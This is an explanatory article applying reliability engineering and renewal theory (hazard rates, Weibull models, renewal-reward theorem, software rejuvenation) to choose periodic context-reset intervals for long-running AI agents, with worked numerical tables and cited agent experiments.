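# Periodic context resets and renewal models of AI agent reliability

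## Context resets and the argument for scheduling them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, together with the software that drives the loop. At each step the model receives a body of text and produces more text, which may include a request to run a command, open a file or query a website. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop can run for hours or days, during which the agent accumulates messages, tool results, notes and changes to whatever it is working on, and some of what it accumulates is wrong. A context reset clears the messages and tool results by ending the session and starting a new one that receives only a summary, notes and files. Periodic resets do this at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The argument for them comes from reliability engineering and from renewal theory,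 the part of probability theory that deals with systems that repeatedly return to a fresh start.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran thirteen agents for thirty hours each and started a new session for each agent every hour. Each agent was an instance of Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, that controlled a body on a small simulated island and had no assigned task. Five minutes before each reset, the software told the agent to update its memory files, and the next session began with those files. Claude Code already summarises its history when it grows too long, but Cloos and colleagues found that with this alone the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, and that the hourly resets helped.

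### Where state accumulates

The context window is all the text a model can take into account at one step. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the window has to hold the standing instructions, the tool definitions, every message and tool result, and the output the model is about to produce. Most recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. Each turn adds to the total, and by default earlier messages stay in full.

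In many kinds of work, tool results fill the context window fastest. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) built a research agent that had to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The documents total almost 329,000 tokens, which would overflow a 200,000-token window before the agent wrote anything.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its context, executes its tool calls, and starts and ends its sessions. In the island experiment, it also sent a request to continue whenever the assistant stopped. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, do not change during a run. So if an agent becomes less reliable as it runs, the cause must lie in what the model receives and the conditions under which it acts. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about deployed agents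 in general and treats reliability as a property of the whole harness over its lifetime.

Everything that a run has built up is its accumulated state. It sits in three places, and a reset treats each of them differently.

The context contains the conversation so far, including failed attempts, abandoned plans and any false statements the model has made and not corrected.

Agents store notes outside the context window, usually in files, and read them back when needed. On the island, each agent kept one file of events and another of knowledge and techniques. These files grew at a roughly constant rate over the thirty hours, and the agents rarely deleted anything. The files also contained mistakes. One agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, but later came across the note, tried again from a greater height and succeeded. Zhu and colleagues write the general process as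 M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t)), where M(t) is the stored memory at session t, H(t) here is the dialogue of that session and U is the procedure that writes the new memory. Because old memory is an input to new memory, an error or omission can pass from one session to the next.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a database or a mailbox. On the island, it consisted of twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and an object thrown into the sea stayed lost until the next reset. Cloos and colleagues restored the island to its initial condition at every hourly reset, so their resets cleared the context and the environment but kept the notes. Resetting the environment is rarely practical for working agents, because restoring a company's code to its state an hour earlier would discard the hour's work.

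### What counts as a context reset

A context reset empties the context window and starts a fresh session that receives only a handoff, which is the summary, notes and files passed on from the previous session. In Anthropic's account of its own coding harnesses, the handoff carries the previous agent's state and the next steps. VentureBeat quotes the company's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", so the work would stop without a handoff. On the island, the harness copied the full knowledge file and a one-line summary of each recorded event into the new session's instructions. The details of those events remained in a file that the agent could open.

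A cycle is the stretch of operation between two resets. Its planned length is the reset interval, τ, which was one hour in the island runs.

Compaction is the closest of several operations that resemble a reset. It replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary while the same session continues. OpenAI describes it as a way to shrink the context while preserving the state that later turns need, and its servers can compact automatically once the token count crosses a threshold set by the developer. In the version that He describes, the summary covers the whole transcript, made up of messages, tool calls, tool results and any earlier summary. Anthropic distinguishes the two operations by continuity, since the same agent continues with a shortened history after compaction, whereas a reset starts a new agent with no history, which depends entirely on the handoff. The difference can be small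 in practice, because a handoff that consists only of a conversation summary gives the model much the same text as compaction would. It matters most when the harness reloads instructions and files from outside the conversation, and when it resets on a timed schedule without waiting for the context window to fill.

A retry happens after a failure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, describes a hosted service for long-running agents in which the agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated computing environment. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which may decide to try again in a new container. The model keeps its existing context, which now includes the failed attempt.

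Crash recovery is meant to restore all of a session's accumulated state, including its mistakes, whereas a reset deliberately leaves most of the context behind. The same service stores a log of all session events outside the harness. When the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event.

A model also starts with an empty context when it begins an unrelated task, as when a customer-service agent opens a new session for each caller. But no work continues from one caller to the next, so there is no handoff and no run for the resets to divide into cycles.

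### Hazard, survival and the Weibull model

Whether resets help depends on how the risk of failure changes with time. Failure here means the first moment at which the agent stops working correctly. It may crash, go idle, repeat itself without progress, or produce a wrong result and build on it. The last is often a silent failure, in which the agent keeps running and nobody receives an alert. Let the age t be the agent's running time since its latest fresh start.

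The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by age t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is the failure rate at age t among runs that have not yet failed. Over a short period Δt, the probability that a run still working at age t will fail is approximately h(t) × Δt. Adding up the hazard from the start to age t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the two functions are linked by

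S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

By definition, survival falls at a rate equal to the hazard times the share of runs still working, and solving that equation gives the exponential.

When an agent acts in distinct steps, the hazard is a probability. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and records when each first makes a "claim", a move that ends its episode. The hazard at step t is the probability that an agent makes a claim at that step, given that it has not made one before. The same calculation works for any event defined as a failure.

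The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a reason this might hold for agents. If a task is a long chain of equal steps, each step has the same independent chance of ending the attempt, and success requires completing them all, then the success rate falls exponentially with task length. The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are then about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322).

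The Weibull model allows the hazard to change. It sets

H(t) = (t/η)^k, so that h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1).

Here η is a time scale. A run has a 37% chance of surviving to age η, whatever the value of k. The hazard rises with age when the shape parameter k is above 1, stays constant when k equals 1, and falls when k is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses the same model with the letter s in place of η. But Zhao and Ord both measure t as the time a human would need for the task, while in the argument for resets t is the agent's own running time.

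Suppose that a hypothetical agent has an η of 10 hours and a k of 2, which gives a hazard of 0.02 × t per hour. Of 1,000 runs, about 10 fail in the first hour. After five hours 779 are still working, and 81 of those, or roughly one in ten, fail in the sixth hour. After ten hours 368 remain, and 70 of those, or nearly one in five, fail in the eleventh hour. Fewer runs fail in the eleventh hour than in the sixth, but the hazard almost doubles because it measures the risk to each run still working.

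Other values of k with the same η give a very different picture early and late in a run.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at 1 hour (per hour) | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Hazard at 10 hours (per hour) | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Chance of surviving 1 hour | 73% | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of surviving 10 hours | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Chance of surviving 20 hours | 24% | 14% | 2% |

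A reset replaces an old run with a new one. At ten hours, this lowers the hazard for the agent with k = 2, leaves it unchanged for the agent with k = 1, and raises it for the agent with k = 0.5, whose runs are most likely to fail early on.

### The argument in four premises

The idea of scheduling such exchanges comes from the maintenance of ageing software. A server program that runs for weeks may leak memory, keep files locked and accumulate numerical errors until it fails. In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories identified restarting the program before it fails as a cost-effective remedy, known as software rejuvenation. The argument for applying this to agents has four premises.

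1. The hazard rises with the state that an agent accumulates during a run. As the context fills and errors collect in it, the next hour becomes more dangerous than the last. In the Weibull model this means that k is above 1.
2. A reset returns the agent to its starting condition. Its age goes back to zero, and its hazard goes back to that of a new run. Reliability theory calls such an event a renewal: the system is statistically identical to a new one, whatever happened before.
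3. Successive cycles are alike and independent. Each has the same distribution of times to failure, and a failure in one cycle makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely.
4. A reset costs less than the failures it averts. Anthropic lists the direct costs as a more complicated harness, additional tokens and delay. On the island the warning came five minutes before the end of each hour, so the preparation of the handoff could take up to a twelfth of the running time. To this one has to add the time the new session spends reading, and any work that has to be done again.

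The premise about the starting condition concerns the agent at the moment of the reset. The premise about successive cycles also covers what the agent encounters afterwards, because the work might get harder from one cycle to the next even if the agent started every session in perfect condition.

If the first three premises hold, the hazard follows a sawtooth pattern. It rises during each cycle, drops at the reset and rises again along the same curve, never exceeding h(τ), its value at the end of a full cycle. For the invented agent with k = 2, hourly resets keep the hazard at or below 0.02 per hour, and resets every five hours keep it at or below 0.10. A run that survived thirty hours without a reset would face a hazard of 0.60 per hour.

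The long-run failure rate is therefore bounded, and the operator can set it by choosing τ. Failures still occur, and the chance of at least one grows with the length of the job, but their rate no longer depends on how many days the agent has been running. The fourth premise makes the bound worth the resets it requires. It also limits how short the operator should make the interval, since every reset has a downside even when the agent was working well.

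## The renewal model of an agent reset at a fixed interval

The simplest version of the model assumes that each reset takes no time, removes all accumulated errors, and keeps all the information the new session needs. Real resets take time and may leave some errors in place, but ignoring both complications isolates the effect of the hazard's shape, which can by itself determine whether resets help or harm.

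### Renewal and regenerative processes

A renewal process is a sequence of events separated by random gaps that are independent of each other and follow the same probability distribution. *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards* (Vlasiou, 2014) gives the classic example of a machine component that an operator replaces when it fails or after a set time, whichever comes first. Each new component has the same distribution of lifetimes as the last, so the replacements form a renewal process. The gaps can follow almost any distribution with a finite mean. If they are exponential, the hazard between events is constant and the process is a Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur at random.

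A renewal process describes only when events happen, while a regenerative process also describes what the system does between them. At certain moments the system starts over, meaning that its behaviour from then on is independent of what happened earlier and has the same distribution as it had from the beginning. For an agent reset at a fixed interval, these moments are the resets, and the process includes everything relevant to failure, such as the contents of the context window and the number of uncorrected errors in it.

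The renewal model requires only that the pattern of failures repeat after each reset. The work can still accumulate, as when a code repository grows with every cycle. Even so, the requirement is demanding, because the tenth handoff must be as good as the first.

A reset also has to erase differences between runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average hazard among all runs that have survived to a given step from the hazard of a particular run, which may depend on everything that has happened in it. Two agents of the same age can therefore face quite different risks, for example if only one has just made an error. After a perfect reset, their risks are equal again.

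The first cycle may have a different pattern of failures, because the agent's first session starts from the user's instructions and has no handoff to read. Vlasiou notes that the long-run results still hold, because a single unusual cycle has no effect on an average over very many cycles.

### Survival through many cycles

To get through n cycles without a failure, the agent has to survive each of them. The chance of surviving the first is S(τ). After a perfect reset the chance of surviving the next is again S(τ), whatever happened before, so the probabilities multiply:

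probability of surviving n cycles = S(τ)^n.

If the agent has completed n cycles of length τ and is partway through another at time t, the probability that it has survived is S(τ)^n × S(t − nτ), where the last factor covers only the time since the latest reset.

Because S(τ) equals exp(−H(τ)), surviving n cycles has probability exp(−nH(τ)). Those cycles last nτ hours in total, so the average failure rate is

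H(τ)/τ.

H(τ)/τ is the hazard averaged over one cycle of length τ. For the illustrative agent, with η = 10 hours and k = 2, the hazard rises from zero to 0.04 per hour over a two-hour cycle and averages 0.02. This is the average risk for a surviving agent checked at a random moment. Maintenance engineers use the same quantity. *Effective failure rate*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a formula for items with Weibull lifetimes and regular maintenance. The formula uses the item's mean life, but it reduces to τ^(k−1)/η^k, which is H(τ)/τ.

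The mean time to first failure takes one more step. The mean of any lifetime equals the area under its survival curve. With resets, that curve consists of copies of the first cycle, each lower than the one before by a factor of S(τ). If A is the area under S from 0 to τ, the total area is

A × (1 + S(τ) + S(τ)² + …).

The series in brackets sums to 1/(1 − S(τ)), so

mean time to first failure = (integral of S from 0 to τ) / (1 − S(τ)).

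*REL Under PM*, Auburn University's teaching notes on a reliability textbook by Ebeling, derives this formula and applies it to compressors with η = 120 days and k = 2. Without maintenance, a compressor lasts 106 days on average. If maintenance every 30 days makes it as good as new, the average rises to 485 days, and the chance that it is still running after 160 days rises from 17% to 73%.

### The renewal-reward theorem

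An operator usually wants to know more than when the first failure will come. How many failures will there be per week, how much work will the agent finish, and what will it all cost? The renewal-reward theorem answers such questions from a single cycle. Attach a "reward" to each cycle, which can be any quantity with a finite average: hours of correct work, tokens used, or a cost counted as a negative reward. The theorem then states that

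long-run reward per hour = expected reward per cycle / expected length of a cycle.

Suppose that N cycles have finished by time t. The reward per hour by then is the total reward divided by N, multiplied by N divided by t. By the law of large numbers, the average reward over many independent cycles converges to its expected value. The average cycle length does the same, so the number of cycles per hour converges to one over the expected length. Vlasiou proves the theorem this way and gives a longer argument that the expected reward per hour converges to the same value.

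The reward in a cycle may depend on that cycle's length. A model of agents has to allow this, because a failure that cuts a session short also reduces the work done in it. Only separate cycles have to be independent of each other.

Failures can serve as the reward. Suppose that the harness detects every failure immediately, starts a fresh session and restarts the clock. A cycle then ends either at a failure or after τ hours. It ends in failure with probability 1 − S(τ), and its expected length is the integral of S from 0 to τ. Dividing this probability by the expected length gives the number of failures per hour, which is exactly one over the mean time to first failure. For the illustrative agent with a two-hour interval, about 39 of every 1,000 cycles end in failure and the 1,000 cycles last 1,974 hours, so a failure occurs every 50.3 hours on average. That is 0.0199 failures per hour, slightly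 below the 0.02 given by H(τ)/τ, because restarting after a failure skips the rest of that cycle, when the risk is highest. A silent failure breaks the assumption because the harness does not detect it and trigger a restart.

The theorem divides the expected useful time per cycle by the expected cycle length. Suppose half of an agent's cycles last two hours and contain 1.8 hours of useful work, while the other half fail after 12 minutes and contain none. The expected useful time is 0.9 hours per cycle and the expected length is 1.1 hours, so the agent does useful work 82% of the time. An easy mistake is to average the useful shares of the two kinds of cycle, 90% and zero, which gives 45%. That figure is too low because it counts the short cycles as heavily as the long ones, even though they take up much less time.

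If the reward is the time the agent spends working correctly, the theorem gives the agent's availability, which is the expected working time per cycle divided by the expected cycle length, where the cycle length includes time spent on repairs and resets.

### The same schedule with three hazards

The effect of resets on a Weibull agent depends on the shape parameter k. Over n periods of length τ, the cumulative hazard is (nτ/η)^k without resets and n(τ/η)^k with them. Splitting a job into n cycles therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1−k).

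A 24-hour job with a reset every two hours has 12 cycles, so the factor is 1/12 for k = 2, 1 for k = 1 and 2.1 for k = 0.7. The results below all use η = 10 hours.

| | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard over 24 hours, no resets | 5.76 | 2.40 | 1.85 |
| Cumulative hazard over 24 hours, resets every 2 hours | 0.48 | 2.40 | 3.89 |
| Chance of surviving 24 hours, no resets | 0.3% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
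| Chance of surviving 24 hours, resets every 2 hours | 61.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean time to first failure, no resets | 8.9 hours | 10.0 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Mean time to first failure, resets every 2 hours | 50.3 hours | 10.0 hours | 6.0 hours |

With k = 2, the hazard rises the longer an agent works without a reset. It reaches 0.46 per hour after 23 hours, though almost no run without resets lasts that long. Resetting every two hours keeps the hazard at or below 0.04 per hour. The agent goes through the first two hours of the hazard curve twelve times, but its total risk is still far lower than in one 24-hour run without resets.

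With k = 1, resetting the agent does not improve its reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains that under a constant hazard, the median remaining lifespan is the same at every age. A new session is therefore no safer than the old one. ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance* gives the example of a component with a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour that engineers replace every 50 hours. The chance of running for 60 hours without a failure is 54.88% with or without the replacement. The page also shows why people miss this. A graph that restarts at 100% with each replacement never falls below about 61%, so the maintenance seems to keep the component reliable. But after each restart, the graph shows only the new component's chance of survival. The chance that the whole sequence has run without a failure is the product of the survival probabilities of all the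 segments, and it falls at the same rate as it would without replacements.

When k = 0.7, resets make the agent less reliable. The hazard is highest just after the start and then declines, as it might if an agent's worst mistakes came from misunderstanding the task and mostly occurred early in a run. Each reset replaces an older, safer run with a new one at its highest hazard. Eleven resets over 24 hours reduce the chance of survival from about one in six to about one in fifty.

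The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* applies the same reasoning to long plans. It considers an agent with k = 0.7 that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours. One such agent has a 16.1% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If ten fresh agents each take a 16-hour part, each has a 69.4% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. The post attributes the difference to the high hazard at which every fresh agent starts, and notes that under a constant hazard, splitting the plan would not change the chance of success. A sequence of resets has the same structure, with successive sessions in place of the ten agents.

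These comparisons extend to any hazard, not only the Weibull. Perfect resets improve the chance of surviving n full cycles when H(nτ) > nH(τ), meaning that the average hazard over the whole job exceeds the average over one cycle. A steadily rising hazard always meets this condition, and so does one that dips for a while if the later increase outweighs the dip. If a new unit is at least as likely to survive any further period as a unit of any age, reliability theorists call its lifetime "new better than used", and replacement at any interval does not reduce the chance of survival. Marshall and Proschan (1972), in *Classes of distributions applicable in replacement with renewal theory implications*, study families of lifetimes suited to such questions.

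The result for k = 0.7 needs more care than the other two, because a falling hazard can have a cause that resets do not affect. Suppose that each job has a constant hazard, 0.02 per hour for the easy half of jobs and 0.30 per hour for the hard half. The average hazard starts at 0.16. The hard jobs tend to fail first, so after ten hours most of the surviving jobs are easy and the average hazard among survivors is below 0.04. Data pooled from many jobs would show a hazard that falls sharply with age, although no single run had become safer.

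The chance of surviving 24 hours is 31.0% with or without resets every two hours. Putting the pooled two-hour survival of 75.5% into the formula S(τ)^n gives 3.4% for the case with resets, which is wrong because the formula assumes that cycles are independent. A hard job is still hard after a reset, so all its cycles share the same high risk. Zhao shows that any Weibull curve with k below 1 can arise from a mixture of constant hazards. If a k of 0.7 came entirely from such a mixture, resets would leave survival at 15.8%. Survival would drop to 2.0% only if the hazard fell within each run and successive cycles were independent.

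Researchers still disagree about which column of the table describes actual agents. Ord accepts estimates of k near 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that rises within long runs.

### A bounded rate and a growing total

Resets limit how high the failure rate can rise, but the total risk still grows. With k = 2 and a two-hour interval, each cycle adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard, so the chance that the agent has never failed shrinks towards zero.

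| Length of job | Cycles | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 | 61.9% |
| 2 days | 24 | 38.3% |
| 3 days | 36 | 23.7% |
| 1 week | 84 | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 360 | less than one in a million |

Resets raise the mean time to first failure from 8.9 to 50.3 hours, more than a fivefold improvement, but the mean can mislead. It is only a little over two days, less than a third of a week, and half of all runs have failed by about hour 35. The mean is higher than that because a minority of runs last much longer than the rest.

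Small risks add up in the same way when an agent works in steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99. If a task needs every step to be right, the chance of completing it falls below one half at 69 steps, even though the risk at each step stays at 1%.

Longer jobs therefore need shorter reset intervals to keep the total risk down. For the illustrative agent, the cumulative hazard over a job of T hours is approximately Tτ/η², so doubling the length of the job halves the interval needed for a given level of safety. For a 90% chance of running without failure, the harness would have to reset the agent every 26 minutes on a one-day job, just under every four minutes on a week-long job, and every 53 seconds on a 30-day job.

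How much this matters depends on how much damage a failure does. A company that runs 1,000 of these agents on separate small tasks, and restarts each one as soon as it fails, will see about 20 failures an hour for as long as it runs them. It can plan for that number, so a bound on the rate is enough. But if a single agent has to migrate a database over a week, and one failure would ruin the result, a steady rate of 0.02 per hour means that the migration will almost certainly go wrong. The operator then needs a way to detect and repair errors as well as a schedule of resets.

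### Why the model favours ever shorter intervals

If the hazard rises steadily and resets are perfect and add no overhead, a shorter interval always produces a lower failure rate. The failure rate is the average hazard over the cycle, H(τ)/τ. A rising hazard is above this average at the end of the cycle, so shortening the cycle lowers the average. The derivative of H(τ)/τ is (h(τ) − H(τ)/τ)/τ, which is positive at every τ if the hazard rises throughout.

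For the illustrative agent, the rate is τ/100 per hour. Its chance of surviving a day is 5.6% with resets every 12 hours, 23.7% with resets every six hours, 78.7% with hourly resets and 99.6% with resets every minute. With resets every second, its mean time to first failure would be 41 years.

No agent could do anything useful under such a schedule, because it would lose its session before it had read the handoff. A model in which this schedule is optimal leaves out something essential, most obviously the time or money each reset takes. If that amount is fixed, however small, the total per hour grows without limit as the interval shrinks.

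The result also depends on the Weibull hazard with k = 2 being exactly zero at age zero, which means that a session has no risk of failing at the moment it starts. But some causes of failure don't depend on age, such as a website going down or the model misreading a clear instruction in its first minute. Resets don't reduce the risk from these causes, only the part of the hazard that grows with age. If these causes add a constant 0.01 per hour, the average rate becomes 0.01 + τ/100, and the chance of surviving a day cannot exceed 78.7%, however short the interval.

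A reset can also cause a failure. According to Auburn University, Ebeling's textbook treats the case in which each round of maintenance has some probability of breaking the machine. An agent's equivalent might be a handoff that omits a vital constraint. Even if that happened at 1% of resets, an agent reset every minute would have roughly a one in two million chance of getting through a day without such a failure.

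Finally, the survival function measures only whether the agent has avoided failure, and an agent that does nothing avoids most kinds of failure. The problem shows up in the renewal-reward theorem when the reward is defined as completed work. If the agent needs five minutes at the start of every session to read its handoff and find its place, a five-minute cycle produces no work, and long-run output is zero however rarely the agent fails.

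## The interval that gives the most uptime

Resets and repairs after a failure both take time. Including these times in the renewal model shows which reset interval gives the highest availability and when scheduled resets aren't worthwhile.

Let c be the length of a planned reset in hours, which covers writing the handoff, restarting the session and re-reading files. Let r be the hours needed to repair a detected failure. The examples below assume c = 0.1 (six minutes, close to the five-minute warning in the island experiment) and r = 2.

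### Availability over one cycle

Each cycle starts with a fresh session and the agent as good as new. The agent works until it fails or has worked for τ hours, whichever comes first. If it fails, the cycle ends with a repair that takes r hours. Otherwise, it ends with a reset that takes c hours.

Write F(τ) = 1 − S(τ) for the probability that a cycle ends in failure, and U(τ) for the integral of S from 0 to τ, which is the expected working time per cycle. The renewal-reward theorem then gives

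availability = U(τ) / (U(τ) + c × S(τ) + r × F(τ)).

The expected time lost per cycle is c + (r − c)F(τ), because every cycle costs at least c and a failure adds the difference. Suppose the operator makes the cycle slightly longer. Each extra hour of work brings an expected loss of (r − c)h(τ) hours. The extension pays as long as this is less than the average loss per working hour so far, and the best interval is the point where the two are equal:

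(r − c) × h(τ) = (c + (r − c) × F(τ)) / U(τ).

Rearranging gives the usual form of the condition:

h(τ) × U(τ) − F(τ) = c / (r − c).

For the illustrative agent the right-hand side is 0.1/1.9, or 0.0526. At 2.3 hours the hazard is 0.046 per hour, the expected working time is 2.26 hours and the probability of failure is 0.0515, so the left-hand side is 0.0524. The best interval is therefore just over 2.3 hours.

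| Reset interval | Time spent on resets | Time spent on repairs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28.5% | 0.4% | 71.2% |
| 1 hour | 8.9% | 1.8% | 89.3% |
| 2.3 hours | 3.9% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 hours | 2.0% | 7.1% | 90.9% |
| 6 hours | 1.2% | 10.0% | 88.8% |
| No resets | 0% | 18.4% | 81.6% |

Resetting at the best interval cuts the lost time from about 4.4 hours a day to 1.9. Any interval between about 1.4 and 3.9 hours gives an availability within one percentage point of the maximum. An interval that is too long is still better than no resets, but resetting more often than about every 28 minutes is worse than never resetting, and availability falls towards zero as the interval shrinks.

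### When a finite optimum exists

The left-hand side of the condition starts at zero, and its slope at any age is the slope of the hazard multiplied by U(τ). It can reach c/(r − c) only if the hazard rises. With a constant hazard it stays at zero, and with a falling hazard it drops below zero. In both cases a longer cycle always gives more uptime, so the operator should wait for failures instead of scheduling resets.

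Repairs must also take longer than resets. If r is no greater than c, repairing a failure takes no more time than the reset that would have prevented it, so resetting early only reduces working time.

Even a rising hazard may not produce a finite best interval. If the hazard levels off, the left-hand side approaches one less than the product of the final hazard and the mean time to failure without resets. A finite best interval then exists only if that product exceeds r/(r − c). With the values used here, this threshold is 1.05, and almost any noticeable ageing would raise the product above it. If a repair took only one and a half times as long as a reset, the threshold would be 3.

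Some agents might have a failure rate that falls at first, as misunderstandings of the task surface, and rises later as errors accumulate. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that a planned replacement should never happen while the failure rate is declining, whether the aim is to minimize average cost per unit of time or total discounted cost. Resetting such an agent during the early decline would discard a session just as it was becoming less likely to fail.

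### What happens if the estimates are wrong

For a Weibull hazard, and intervals that are short compared with η, the best interval is approximately

η × (c / ((k − 1)(r − c)))^(1/k).

With k = 2 this is 10 × √(0.1/1.9), or 2.29 hours. The square root makes the schedule less sensitive to errors in c and r. Suppose that repairs effectively take eight hours instead of two, perhaps because nobody notices failures for the first six. The best interval is then 1.1 hours, with an availability of 84.9%. An operator who keeps to the 2.3-hour schedule still gets 81.7%, compared with 52.6% without resets.

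Errors in k can be much more serious. The figures below keep η at 10 hours and show how a schedule designed for k = 2 would affect agents with other hazards.

| Actual k | No resets | Resets every 2.3 hours | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86.4% | 73.6% | 86.4%, no resets |
| 1 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 83.3%, no resets |
| 2 | 81.6% | 91.9% | 91.9%, every 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 81.7% | 94.9% | 95.2%, every 3 hours |

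Mistaking a k of 3 for a k of 2 barely lowers uptime. Scheduling resets for an agent with a k of 0.7 lowers uptime by nearly 13 percentage points, provided that the hazard really falls within each run and the low k does not come from mixing easy and hard jobs. Running an agent with a k of 2 without resets lowers it by about 10 points. An operator therefore gains more from finding out whether the hazard rises at all than from measuring repair times precisely.

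An operator can also estimate the best interval from recorded failure times without assuming a Weibull hazard. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi developed such a method in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* and tried it on simulated failures. The estimated interval settled after about 50 failures, and the estimated cost after about 20. This would happen if quite different intervals near the optimum had nearly the same cost.

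Fifty failures is a lot for an agent project to collect, since the illustrative agent would need about 540 hours, or more than three weeks, of running and repair to produce them. The method also requires every run to continue until it fails, so an operator who already resets the agent on a schedule can't use it with the data from those runs. In *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, Fox (1965) studied a less demanding case, in which the operator knows the shape of the Weibull hazard but not its scale.

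### When the reset itself can cause a failure

To include the risk that the new session misreads the handoff, suppose that every reset adds a fixed amount, a, to the cumulative hazard. When a is small, it is nearly equal to the probability that the reset causes a failure, so a = 0.01 means about one bad reset in a hundred. Each cycle now contributes a + H(τ), and the average failure rate is

(a + H(τ)) / τ.

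For the illustrative agent, the rate is 0.01/τ + τ/100 per hour. As the interval τ grows, the risk from resets falls and the risk from ageing rises. The two are equal at one hour, where the total is lowest, at 0.02 per hour.

| Reset interval | Failure rate per hour | Chance of surviving 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.0425 | 36.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.0250 | 54.9% |
| 1 hour | 0.0200 | 61.9% |
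| 2 hours | 0.0250 | 54.9% |
| 4 hours | 0.0425 | 36.1% |

With perfect resets, a 15-minute interval would give a 94.2% chance of surviving the day. A 1% risk of failure at each reset (a = 0.01) lowers this to 36.1%, because the agent takes that risk 96 times. At that level of risk, no interval gives more than a 61.9% chance of surviving one day or a 3.5% chance of surviving a week. Doing better requires more reliable handoffs or slower ageing.

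Guo, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications*, analysed the same trade-off for control software that has to run for long periods without failing. In their system, the main processor passes its urgent tasks over a network to a backup before it restarts, and takes them back afterwards. Each transfer succeeds with probability ρ, so the risk per restart corresponds to a = −2 ln ρ. In the notation used here, their best interval is

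η × (a / (k − 1))^(1/k).

The interval that gives the most uptime does not depend on how long the whole job lasts. In one simulation, one transfer in a million failed. The system could run for 151 units of time with a 99.97% chance of no failure if it restarted after every unit, and for 1,004 units if it restarted after every ten.

The best interval for avoiding any failure can be very different from the best interval for uptime. If failures are repairable, a bad handoff loses two hours about once in every hundred resets, which adds only 0.02 hours to the average time lost per reset. This moves the interval with the highest availability from 2.3 to 2.5 hours and lowers availability from 91.9% to 91.2%. If one failure would ruin the job, the same agent should reset every hour.

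The interval should also be shorter if an agent's performance declines before it fails. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation*, model a server that slows down as it ages, so that its queue fills up and it turns requests away. In their model, the interval that loses the fewest requests is much shorter than the one that maximises availability, and losses at the longer interval are very high. An agent whose work gets worse for an hour before it fails would have the same problem, because the availability formula counts that hour as uptime.

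### From replacing vacuum tubes to restarting servers

The availability calculation is older than software maintenance. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, used renewal theory to find the maintenance schedule with the highest "limiting efficiency", their term for availability. Barlow later developed the theory in a book with Frank Proschan.

*A New Policy for Preventive Maintenance* (Makabe and Morimura, 1963) restates two policies that Barlow and Hunter compared. Policy I, for simple equipment such as vacuum tubes, is age replacement, in which the operator renews the item at failure or at a set age, as in the formula above.

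Policy II is for complex equipment such as computers. The operator overhauls the machine after a fixed number of operating hours and repairs any failures in between without lowering its failure rate. The equivalent for an agent is a harness that fixes a failure and lets the same session continue with its old context. Availability is then τ/(τ + c + rH(τ)), where H(τ) is the expected number of failures per cycle. For the illustrative agent, the best interval hardly changes, at 2.2 hours with an availability of 91.8%. Without resets, however, failures would become more and more frequent and availability would fall towards zero, whereas under Policy I it would be 81.6%. Scheduled resets therefore improve availability more in a harness whose repairs keep the old context.

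In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) applied this kind of reasoning to programs that run continuously. They built a reusable module for rejuvenation, or planned restarts, and reported on its use at AT&T, including in a system that collected telephone billing data.

The model by Huang and colleagues has four states. The program starts in a robust state, in which it cannot fail. After a random time it moves to a "failure probable" state, in which it still works but may fail at any moment. It then either fails and is repaired or undergoes a planned restart, and both return it to the robust state. All the waiting times are exponential, so the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the program has been in it. The hazard still rises with time since the last restart, because a newly restarted program is almost certainly still robust and one that has run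 for a long time probably is not. Huang and colleagues used the model to calculate the expected downtime and its cost, and to derive the conditions under which rejuvenation is worthwhile.

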